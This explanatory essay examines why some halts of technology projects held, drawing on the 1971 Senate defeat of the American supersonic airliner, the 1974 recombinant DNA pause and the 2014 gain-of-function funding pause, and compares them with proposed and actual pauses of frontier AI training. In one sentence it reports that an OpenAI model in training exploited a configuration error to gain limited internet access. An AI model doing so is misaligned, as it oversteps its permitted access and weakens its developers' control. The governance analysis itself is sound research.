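# Technology projects halted midstream: why some halts held, and how frontier AI compares

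## What counts as a halt, and how to tell whether it held

In March 1971 the United States Senate refused to keep funding a supersonic airliner whose prototypes were already under construction, and the project never resumed. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then allowed it again a little over three years later.

Governments, companies and scientists have decided to halt a fair number of technologies after large sums had gone into them and before anyone was using them routinely. Scholars have paid these decisions little attention. In *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) found plenty of research on how technologies arise and spread, but very little on how people end them on purpose. Some researchers now want governments to be able to stop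 the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence, and earlier halts offer some evidence of whether such a stop could last.

A halt is a decision that stops work already under way on a technology, permanently or temporarily. It is midstream if it comes after someone has committed substantial money or staff and before the technology is in routine use. A termination is a halt with no stated plan to resume. A moratorium is an agreed or declared stop, usually temporary, on a whole class of work. A conditional pause is a halt that ends once a stated condition holds. The 2014 stop on virus research is a clear example, because the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research.

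Actual usage is looser than this. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, called the 2014 measure a moratorium, and it was also that, because it covered a class of work. Writers on AI often use "halt" to mean something much bigger. For Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the main goal of a halt is to stop AI capabilities from advancing anywhere in the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow such a halt to be lifted once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. That is also a conditional pause, but people may disagree for decades about whether confidence is justified, whereas the adoption of a policy has a clear date.

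Lists of abandoned technologies tend to mix halts with other things. Some of the technologies were never begun. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), includes the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, which was never built. Nobody had to dismiss a workforce or scrap a prototype, so the case has little to teach about stopping a project with momentum. Other entries are bans on use. The European Union phased out the incandescent light bulb, an old technology, in steps between 2009 and 2012, when, as Stegmaier and colleagues point out, shops already sold many kinds of efficient bulb that could replace it. A technology can also fade away without anyone deciding that it should, and *Killing the coal* distinguishes this passive process from an active phase-out.

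Projects that failed technically do not count as halts either, since closing a project that engineers cannot make work takes no restraint. They are the hardest to separate from real halts because the usual evidence that a project failed is that it closed.

### What there is to stop in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains how these models are built and used. A model is a network of many simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on examples, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. A run uses computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure to run them.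 The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they do not. Inference is the use of the trained model.

"Stopping AI" could mean stopping several different things. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training, post-training and inference, and restricting one leaves the others running. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so halting only the largest pre-training runs would leave much of the progress unrestricted. The weights also remain after a run stops. A developer can store them and resume later, and if it has published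 them, nobody can recall them.

Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI systems, so AI as a whole is in routine use. But the next model is midstream in the same sense as the airliner was, because it is half trained and has not been released.

### The cases

Biologists stopped their own work twice before the government's pause of 2014. The first time, they halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) credits this halt to the Asilomar conference, but the call for it went out in a letter of July 1974, before the conference met. The second halt was a year-long moratorium on research with the avian influenza virus H5N1. Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, traces it to two groups that had enabled the virus to spread through the air between ferrets.

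The recent cases come from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In September, OpenAI stopped a longer list of work after a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates of that pause.

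| When | What stopped | Who stopped it | Kind of halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1971, for good | The American supersonic airliner | The US Senate, by refusing funds | Termination |
| From July 1974 | Certain recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists, voluntarily | Moratorium |
| 2012, for about a year | Research on H5N1 influenza | The influenza researchers, voluntarily | Moratorium |
| 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | New federal funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The US government | Conditional pause |
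| Summer 2026, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | Conditional pause |
| September 2026, for 11 days, to 1 October | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models, and internal use of them | OpenAI | Conditional pause |

Maas also names nuclear-powered aircraft and nuclear-powered cruise missiles, two Cold War projects that the United States gave up in the 1960s.

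### Four tests of whether a halt held

A halt held if the work stayed stopped, within the place and scope the halt covered, for as long as the people who ordered it intended. Four tests help judge this, and a halt can do well on one and badly on another.

Duration is the easiest to measure, but it means little unless compared with the intended length. The Senate set no end date for the airliner halt, and the project has not resumed 55 years later. The planners of the 2014 pause hoped it would last less than a year, but it lasted three years and two months because it could not be lifted until a new policy was ready, and the policy was late. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), from the main American funder of medical research, ended the pause on the day the new review framework came out. By the definition above, the pause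 held, and so did OpenAI's 11-day stop if it ended when the repairs were complete. But a stop that held for 11 days is very weak evidence about whether the same company could keep the same work stopped for a year.

Coverage is how much of the work stopped. The 2014 pause targeted "gain-of-function" research, which improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. It applied only to new federal funding for experiments on three kinds of virus, and only where an experiment could reasonably be expected to make the virus more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Researchers with existing grants or private money were only asked to join voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant exceptions for urgent reasons of public health or national security. When the pause ended, Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*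 reported the director of NIH as saying that the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout. OpenAI's summer pause was also partial. The company continued smaller training runs while the largest one waited, and some work on Astra, its newest model, continued where it met the new security rules.

The next check is for displacement, where the stopped work carries on in another country, in another institution or in secret. A halt that binds only one funder makes this more likely. A rival's own programme doesn't count as displacement, because it would have existed anyway. When the Senate voted, the British and French already had Concorde and the Soviet Union had the Tu-144, so the American decision didn't displace work to them, though their programmes would still matter to someone who wanted no supersonic airliners at all. Secret work is the main difficulty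 for this test, because a verdict of "no displacement" usually means only that nobody has found any yet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

The last test is whether anyone with the means tried to restart the work. The House of Representatives voted 201 to 195 to continue funding the airliner seven weeks after the Senate had refused, according to the roll-call record in Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*. A week later the Senate rejected the revival 58 to 37, a wider margin than the first time, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). For the virus research, the evidence comes from the end of the pause, when some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments, as CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function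 research pause, offer guidance* reported. At least some of the demand for the work had therefore lasted through the pause.

### Why it matters whether anyone wanted to resume

The restart test deserves more weight than the other three, at least if the aim is to learn about restraint. The length of time a project has stayed closed is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone held back. A project closed for thirty years may have stayed closed because something stopped people who had money and wanted to reopen it. It may also have stayed closed because nobody wanted to reopen it, in which case the decision to halt it made no difference to how long it stayed closed.

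The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides "that wouldn't directly affect that actor". The technology has to be within the actor's reach, and the concern has to be harm to somebody else or an ethical objection. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a separate AI Impacts list, covers cases where a strong incentive failed for other reasons. One candidate is the "AI winters", the periods when funding for AI research collapsed.

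Halts and resisted temptations overlap only partly. Many resisted temptations, if that is what they are, involve technologies that hardly got started, and a halt can pass all four tests without being a resisted temptation. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, called the vote against the airliner "distressing and disappointing" and spoke of tens of thousands of workers and of American leadership in aerospace. Some people badly wanted the airliner, then, but whether the Senate resisted a temptation depends on why the senators voted as they did. A senator who simply thought the aircraft was a poor use of public money was not giving up something they wanted for the sake of others.

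Even what developers stood to gain by going ahead can be hard to establish. AI Impacts investigated three cases where the value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and concluded that the biggest reason to doubt them was uncertainty about who could have captured that value. For instance, earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by being two months faster.

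Maas thinks the opposite mistake is more common. When a state drops a promising technology because of its risks or cost, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. In his view, people therefore underestimate how often states have shown restraint. He may well be right, but his general argument can't show that any particular case was restraint. That requires evidence from the time, such as budget requests from officials, votes that supporters lost, or statements by engineers that the machine would work.

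### Authority, cost and rivalry

The tests establish whether a halt held. To understand why, it helps to ask the same questions about every case, starting with who could order the stop and who could undo it. The airliner depended on an appropriation, a legislature's grant of money for a fixed period, which lapses unless renewed. Its opponents needed only to block the renewal, and a president who wanted the aircraft could not pay for it alone. When OpenAI pauses its own training, OpenAI also decides when to restart.

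Money already spent is a sunk cost, which neither stopping nor continuing can recover, but it still affects how people think. Stopping also requires new spending. After rejecting the revival, the Senate voted 92 to 3 to make termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the aircraft. The restart cost is the extra money and time needed to resume after the teams, contracts and equipment have gone. If it is high, a halt becomes harder to reverse as time passes. But time may add very little difficulty if the work can restart from a stored file on chips that are still running.

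Rivalry concerns how people the halt does not bind respond to it. They may also stop, carry on as before, or speed up. If the halt rests on an agreement, each side needs verification, a way to check that the other has stopped. A halt can also create an overhang, a stock of resources that builds up during the halt and allows a jump in capability when work resumes. For AI, the obvious candidates are chips and research ideas. Verification is the least ready part of the plans for an AI halt. Barnett and colleagues compared five such plans and found that most rely on technical measures that do not yet exist even as working prototypes, such as chips that can report their own location.

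## How Congress ended the American supersonic airliner

The American supersonic transport, or SST, was a response to Concorde. In June 1963 the airline Pan Am took options on six of the planned British-French aircraft, and the next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a better one. According to *Advice and Dissent*, the goals he gave Congress included a weight of 350,000 pounds, a cruising speed of more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, and operating costs comparable to those of ordinary jets.

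Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, which would have carried about 300 people at 1,800 miles an hour. Its wings were to swing back for supersonic flight, but the design proved much too heavy. By 1967 the estimated weight had reached 675,000 pounds, according to HistoryNet, and in 1968 Boeing replaced the swinging wings with fixed ones. By then, according to American Heritage (2000), the 2707 could not be expected to enter service before 1978, six years after the date planned for Concorde.

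### Who paid, and how often they had to agree

The government at first planned to pay 75 per cent of the development cost, but in 1964 the Johnson administration raised the share to 90 per cent. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, calls the project the first civilian aircraft programme that the US government had sponsored and directed. In return, the government would get two prototypes, 100 hours of test flights and a royalty on every airliner sold. Supporters expected the royalties to repay the public investment after 300 sales.

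The royalty argument had two flaws. Before the public could collect royalties, someone had to find another $3 billion to $4 billion to put the aircraft into production, and nobody had said who would. The contract terms were also narrow. Representative Brooks warned the House on 17 March that the public would recover its money only if the aircraft met certain conditions, such as titanium construction and a design speed of at least Mach 2.2 (Congressional Record, 1971).

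The prototype money came from annual appropriations that both the House and the Senate had to approve, so opponents could block a renewal by winning in one chamber if that chamber then refused to compromise. For most of a decade they were far from doing so. The Senate voted for the SST by 54 to 19 in 1967 and by 58 to 22 in December 1969. The margins were wide partly because Boeing was redesigning the aircraft and did not need much money.

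That changed in 1970, when Boeing was ready to build. The Nixon administration asked for $290 million, the largest request in the programme's history, while the Vietnam War was straining the budget. In April, the first Earth Day drew millions of people's attention to the environment, and some of its teach-ins covered the SST.

### From one lost vote to the end of the money

The main votes, from Bell and from the roll calls in Voteview, went as follows.

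| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 May 1970 | House | Remove all $290 million | Failed, 86 to 102 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Remove all $290 million | Passed, 52 to 41 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | Accept the Senate's cut | Failed, 174 to 213 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Remove all further funds | Passed, 215 to 204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Put the funds back | Failed, 46 to 51 |
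| 12 May 1971 | House | Spend the termination money on construction | Passed, 201 to 195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike out the construction money | Passed, 58 to 37 |

Work on the airliner continued after the Senate refused to fund it in December 1970. A conference committee, in which members of both chambers reconcile their versions of a bill, restored $210 million. Opponents in the Senate responded with a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. This held up the budget of the whole Department of Transportation, and two attempts to end the debate failed. On 29 December the Senate killed the committee's text by tabling it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023).

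Congress then agreed to fund the SST until 30 March 1971, at a rate of $210 million a year, and promised a separate vote on the aircraft before the money ran out. The promise of a separate vote helped the opponents, because until then the SST had been one item in a large transport bill, and a member could vote for the bill without defending the airliner.

A change in House procedure also made it harder for members to hide their positions. The House had long decided amendments by "teller votes", in which members were counted but not named. From 1971 it could record the names, and Sidney Yates of Illinois, who led the opposition in the House, asked for a recorded vote on 18 March. Bell points out that members could no longer quietly support the SST while posing as neutral. Yates won by 217 to 203, and by 215 to 204 when the House confirmed the result in a formal roll call. Six days later the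 Senate refused to restore the money. Since the two chambers now agreed, a conference committee could not restore it either.

### The revival of May 1971

The day after the Senate vote, Bob Withington, who ran the programme at Boeing, told a reporter, "We are out of the S.S.T." NZPA-Reuter also quoted William Magruder, the government's SST administrator, who thought the chances of finding private money before the deadline were extremely remote. Officials in Tokyo denied rumours of a billion-dollar Japanese offer. By early April, according to Aviation Week (1971), the settled view at Boeing, at the engine maker General Electric and in Congress was that nobody could revive the prototypes. Time reported that Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, dispersed its design team and closed the factory in Seattle.

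A bill before the House in May contained about $85 million for termination payments to the contractors. Edward Boland of Massachusetts tried to revive the project by moving to spend that money on continued construction instead. The Nixon administration backed him, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST II* (1971).

Boland could have proposed this earlier, in committee, where he said he had the votes. Yates thought Boland had waited to keep opponents from organising over the weekend. Boland said in the Congressional Record for 12 May that he had waited because such a close question belonged to the full House. The SST would have survived if seven members had changed sides in March.

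Boland's main argument was about cost. The government had spent $864 million by the end of March, and closing the project would cost another $156 million, including $58.5 million to repay airlines that had put in their own money. Finishing and testing the prototypes would bring the total to $1,342 million. He presented the choice as writing off about a billion dollars or spending roughly a third of a billion more to get two aircraft.

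He was right to compare the cost of finishing with the cost of stopping. By his figures, finishing would take $478 million in new spending and stopping would take $156 million, a difference of $322 million. But he admitted that the total could rise, since slowdowns and stoppages add to costs, and his figure did not include the billions needed for production. Yates called the $85 million "bait" for much larger requests. David Obey of Wisconsin expected the same supporters to return in a few years and ask the public to pay for production as well.

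It was also unclear how much Boeing wanted the work to resume. Thomas Pelly of Washington, the company's home state, supported the amendment but told the House that Boeing would be "far ahead" financially if the amendment failed, because the company would get its money back and pay off debts. Brock Adams, another member from Washington, said Boeing would have to put in $200 million of its own over two years if the work resumed.

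Boland won, and the House confirmed the result by 201 to 197, as The Harvard Crimson's *House Revives SST* reported. The Senate margin against the project then grew from five votes in March to 21 in May, probably partly because senators would now have been paying to reassemble a team rather than to keep one at work.

HistoryNet gives the Senate's last vote as 58 to 39, on $83.5 million. The table uses the better result, from Bell and the roll call in Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. The roll call also has the better figure for the sum, $85.3 million.

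The arguments about compensation lasted longer. The Senate wanted to pay $155.8 million, and the House cut this to $97.3 million, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Move* (1971). The $58.5 million difference is almost exactly what the airlines were owed.

### Noise, ozone and money

The first objection to the SST was the sonic boom, the shock wave that follows an aircraft along the ground while it flies faster than sound. The government learned early that people disliked it. During tests over St Louis in the early 1960s, 90 per cent of the residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35 per cent found them annoying. When a B-58 bomber set a speed record between New York and Los Angeles, more than 10,000 people complained. Even so, a 1963 bill to ban supersonic flight over the United States died in committee, and Congress kept funding the aircraft for years.

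By 1971 supporters had an answer to most complaints about noise. Advisers to the programme testified that they saw no technical reason why an SST could not meet federal noise standards around airports. The aircraft could also slow down over land to avoid causing sonic booms there. But slowing down hurt the business case, because the SST would be slow on many routes airlines might want to fly. Canada had already banned supersonic flight over its territory, as Yates reminded the House in May.

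A newer worry was that the SST would cause skin cancer. The plane would cruise in the stratosphere, where exhaust stays for years, and some scientists feared that the exhaust would thin the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research thought the danger small. He compared the likely loss of ozone to the difference between living in Washington and living a mile higher in Boulder, Colorado. He said that an estimate of 10,000 extra cancers a year could also be stated as one person in 20,000, though he granted that the cases were not trivial.

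The evidence available in 1971 could not settle whether SSTs would harm the atmosphere. Supporters replied that two prototypes could not harm it and would help answer the question. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon repeated a pledge that the SST would not enter production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. This was a reasonable defence of the prototypes, but it conflicted with the promise of royalties, because the government could not count on 300 sales if the test flights might end the programme.

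Economists did at least as much damage to the project. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, told senators that Concorde was a lemon and the American aircraft a poor long-term investment. When supporters argued that the $800 million already spent must not be wasted, he replied that the same argument would be even stronger after $1,800 million, and advised them to cut their losses. Milton Friedman, who disagreed with Samuelson on most other issues, agreed with him on this one and accused the government of using fallacious arguments.

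The dispute was partly about trade. Magruder had promised at least $17 billion in foreign trade over twenty years. Critics objected that he had ignored what Americans would spend abroad when they flew there on the SST. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, had also written that the aircraft would worsen the balance of payments unless a foreign rival proved viable.

Jobs were the best political argument for continuing the project. Aerospace employment fell from over 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. The trade unions campaigned for the SST alongside the manufacturers, and *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial of March 1971, noted that their joint group had spent $350,000 on advertising. But only 4,800 people in Seattle were working on the project when the Senate first refused to fund it. The economist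 Wassily Leontief estimated that it would create fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future and would take ten to fifteen years to create 200,000.

### Did protest kill a live project?

Three years after the votes, Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress to find out why they had voted as they did, paying special attention to those who had changed sides. Consistent supporters and consistent opponents mostly gave environmental groups much of the credit or blame for the defeat. But members who had switched from support to opposition more often gave other reasons for their own votes. Many still liked the idea of an SST but objected to the price, or wanted the government to pay for ordinary public transport first.

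Bell concluded that neither the environmental case nor the economic case would have been enough alone. The survey is limited evidence because the initial response was disappointing, memories had faded, and politicians may prefer to remember a vote as prudent rather than as a concession to protesters. Still, the House vote was 215 to 204, so removing either group of opponents would very likely have changed the result.

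The SST might have failed even if Congress had not stopped it. By 1971 it was late, its estimated price had climbed to nearly $40 million, and the airlines were short of money. Twenty-six airlines still had orders for a total of 122 aircraft, but that was less than half the number needed for the government to break even. Obey said that Magruder had approached private financiers and that several had told him the project was too risky. Najeeb Halaby, who had launched the programme as head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later decided that the aircraft would have been a financial disaster for everyone involved.

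Boeing was building the prototypes, the government expected to finish testing them by the end of 1973, and 46 senators and 204 representatives were willing to fund them. If a few votes had gone the other way in March, the two aircraft would probably have flown. Congress therefore stopped an active development programme, though the fleet of airliners that many protesters feared was much less likely to be built.

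And poor economics did not guarantee that the fleet would never appear, as Concorde shows.

### Why Concorde went on

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde. Their agreement had the status of a treaty and had no withdrawal clause. If one country withdrew, the other could take it to the International Court and claim hundreds of millions in compensation. Many in the British government came to regret joining as the cost grew, reaching about five times the first estimate by 1973. France wanted the aircraft for national prestige and to build up its industry, and had no interest in cancelling.

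Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, told a congressional committee in 1970 that Britain would have dropped out of the Concorde project years earlier if it had looked only at cost and benefit. According to Bell's account of her testimony, Britain stayed in because of its treaty with France, the loss of face and 60,000 jobs.

Americans worried about jobs and prestige too, but the British had no easy occasion to stop. The American money lapsed unless both chambers of Congress voted for more, so a deadlock favoured the opponents, whereas Britain would have had to break a treaty to end Concorde, so a deadlock there kept the project going. If the two countries had swapped arrangements, it is quite possible that only the American aircraft would have entered service.

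Supporters of each project also used the other as an argument for their own. Some members of the House who had opposed the SST in March voted to revive it in May, and John Myers of Indiana gave Concorde as one of his reasons. President Pompidou of France had flown in Concorde for 77 minutes five days before that vote. Concorde's manufacturers met in April 1971, a month after Congress stopped funding the SST, and decided unanimously to continue.

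### Why nobody brought it back

In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The ban came too late to explain the votes of 1971, but it made a later return less attractive, because any new SST would have had to make its money on routes over the oceans.

Pan Am and TWA, another large American airline, dropped their options to buy Concorde in 1973. Concorde carried about 100 passengers, while the slower Boeing 747, in service since 1970, could hold up to 452. A fully loaded Concorde burned over six times as much fuel per passenger mile as a 747, according to figures in Bell. Only the state-owned airlines of Britain and France bought it, and American Heritage says they had no choice. The two governments absorbed billions in development costs. Concorde flew until 2003, but it never gave the United States a commercial reason to catch up.

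The fear in 1971 was that foreign manufacturers would take over the airliner market. Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 did go ahead, but both lost money. If Concorde had been profitable, Congress would have come under much heavier pressure to reverse itself, and the halt might well have ended within a few years.

Boeing later worked on another supersonic airliner, the High Speed Civil Transport, with NASA's support and largely at the government's expense. It gave up before building one. A spokesman told American Heritage that the company could not make the price cover the cost, and added, "You and I couldn't afford to fly in the darn things." This time there was no close vote and no national campaign against the aircraft.

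The Senate's decision therefore explains the end of the Boeing 2707, and the lack of a successor in the next few years, much better than it explains the lack of one in the five decades since. By the time the factory had gone, the law, the price of fuel and the example of Concorde all discouraged a new attempt. The law is the easiest of these to change. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight and set noise limits in its place. Repeal would open routes that were closed to Concorde, but it would not reduce the cost of fuel.

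## How biologists stopped their own recombinant DNA experiments

Congress stopped the supersonic airliner over the objections of the people building it. Three years later, a group of molecular biologists asked their own field to stop some of its newest experiments, and there is no record that anyone went ahead with them.

By 1973 researchers could make recombinant DNA by splicing a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Growing the bacteria then produced many copies of the gene. Researchers usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Some biologists feared that *E. coli* carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory and spread those genes among people.

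Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes, to other DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*. Berg put off the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Then, in 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and Berg became chairman of the resulting committee.

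### What the letter of July 1974 asked for

The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in voluntarily putting off two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacterial strains antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

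They were less strict about putting animal genes into bacteria. Many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses, so they wanted scientists to weigh such plans carefully but did not ask them to stop. This left open the work with the most obvious medical use, growing genes such as the one for insulin. The request was narrower than the moratorium on all recombinant DNA research that later accounts, including the National Library of Medicine's, often describe.

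The committee also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. It called for an international meeting of scientists early the next year.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that their request would delay some worthwhile experiments and might end others. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". That condition was vague, but in practice everyone could expect a decision at the meeting.

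The pause barely counts as a midstream halt, because the method was about a year old and the committee asked colleagues not to *initiate* experiments. Nor did it require layoffs on the scale of those at Boeing, which laid off 5,000 workers.

### Why the field went along

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and several of the people who ran them signed the letter. Every gene-splicing result the letter cites had a signatory among its authors. Cohen and Boyer, who invented the technique, both signed, so they were asking for limits on their own experiments. The signatories also had prestige. Besides Berg, the committee included four past or future Nobel laureates, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission.

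Funding also gave biologists a reason to comply. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. It had no rules to enforce in July 1974, so the threat was only implicit, but biologists were used to following the advice of NIH committees and would need grants again. Each laboratory also lost little by waiting as long as its competitors waited too. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts these academic scientists with AI developers, most of whom work for private companies. No common funder backed the 2023 letter asking for a pause on AI experiments.

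The National Library of Medicine calls compliance with the pause universal, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this means only that no breaches were reported. That is still some evidence of compliance, because academic biologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and a paper might have revealed that the work was done during the pause. Publication would not have exposed secret government work, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

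### From a pause to a set of rules

Berg's committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, to meet at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards.

The biologists agreed to match containment to risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. The lowest level required little more than good laboratory hygiene, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. The 1974 letter had asked researchers not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. They could now do so if they used a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that grew poorly outside it. But the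 conference kept some experiments off limits, including work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

Participants also realised that they could make the bacteria part of the containment by breeding strains that would struggle to survive in the outside world. Researchers could then loosen the limits on their own work by developing a safer strain, which would let them do some of the same experiments in a less elaborate laboratory.

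NIH's new advisory committee met as the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The pause on most of the work had lasted seven months.

NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. It gave each class of experiment a physical level of containment, from P1 to P4, and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The scientist in charge of a project was responsible for safety and had to report problems to NIH and to a committee at the institution. New plasmids needed certification before anyone could use them. NIH could amend the rules as researchers gained experience.

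The pause had in effect become a licensing system run by the agency that paid for the research. Most biologists could carry on if they met the conditions, and most did not need to do the few experiments that remained off limits.

### Who broke the rules

The first known breach came in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene. In January the NIH committee had provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than the older ones, but the NIH director still had to certify it before researchers could use it. The laboratory heard about the approval by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a young researcher, apparently took it as permission to start. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it for rat growth hormone.

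The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. Cook-Deegan's chronology contradicts this. Ullrich heard at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, and an NIH official confirmed this to one of the laboratory's directors on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and later repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The directors announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* revealed the breach at the end of September.

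The plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July. The months of silence are more troubling than the experiment, because NIH's system depended on people to report their own breaches. Congress was considering bills to regulate the field that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to a stricter law, so the people who knew about it had a strong reason to keep quiet.

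The other confirmed breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into a patient in Israel and another in Italy while his university was still reviewing his plan, which it rejected the day after he finished. This was displacement on a very small scale, since he took abroad an experiment he could not get approved at home. NIH ended several of his grants, and he resigned as head of his department.

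NIH's funding also gave it power over scientists who thought the rules were pointless. Charles Thomas of Harvard publicly called the dangers "imaginary." His recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months after a required agreement turned out to be missing from NIH's files, even though investigations found that he had followed the safety rules.

NIH had no such power over private companies, because the guidelines bound only research it supported. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily. Congress could have made the rules compulsory, but none of the sixteen bills members introduced on the subject over several years passed. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons: NIH added nonscientists to its committee, evidence grew that the risk of an accident was low, scientists lobbied hard against a law, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits.

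The political fight went far beyond what the 1974 letter had asked for. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. He replied, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do."

### A short delay, as intended

Biologists put off the experiments until the meeting the letter had called for, although many of them wanted to continue and had the means. Their pause is better evidence of restraint than the decades in which nobody tried to bring back the Boeing 2707.

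But they waited only seven months, knowing that a decision was coming. Cook-Deegan doubts that they would have put up with much more. He thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if NIH had made them more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful.

NIH relaxed its restrictions on recombinant DNA research. In his memoir, Fredrickson, its director at the time, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976-78 and calls his chapter on 1979-81 "Winding Down". Researchers had by then worked with engineered genes for several years and found little danger. The Asilomar scientists had written at the start that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

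The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments shows that a small field can stop briefly and agree on rules. The biologists did not give up a valuable technology, and never meant to, so the pause is poor evidence that they could have stopped for decades or would have accepted rules that did not loosen.

### Did the scientists keep outsiders away?

Critics complain that the scientists reduced a large question to one about laboratory safety and then discussed it mostly among themselves. The documents support the complaint about scope. The 1974 letter deals only with biological hazards, and the Asilomar statement gives little more than a sentence to the problems that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture could cause. Neither discusses biological weapons or the alteration of human genes.

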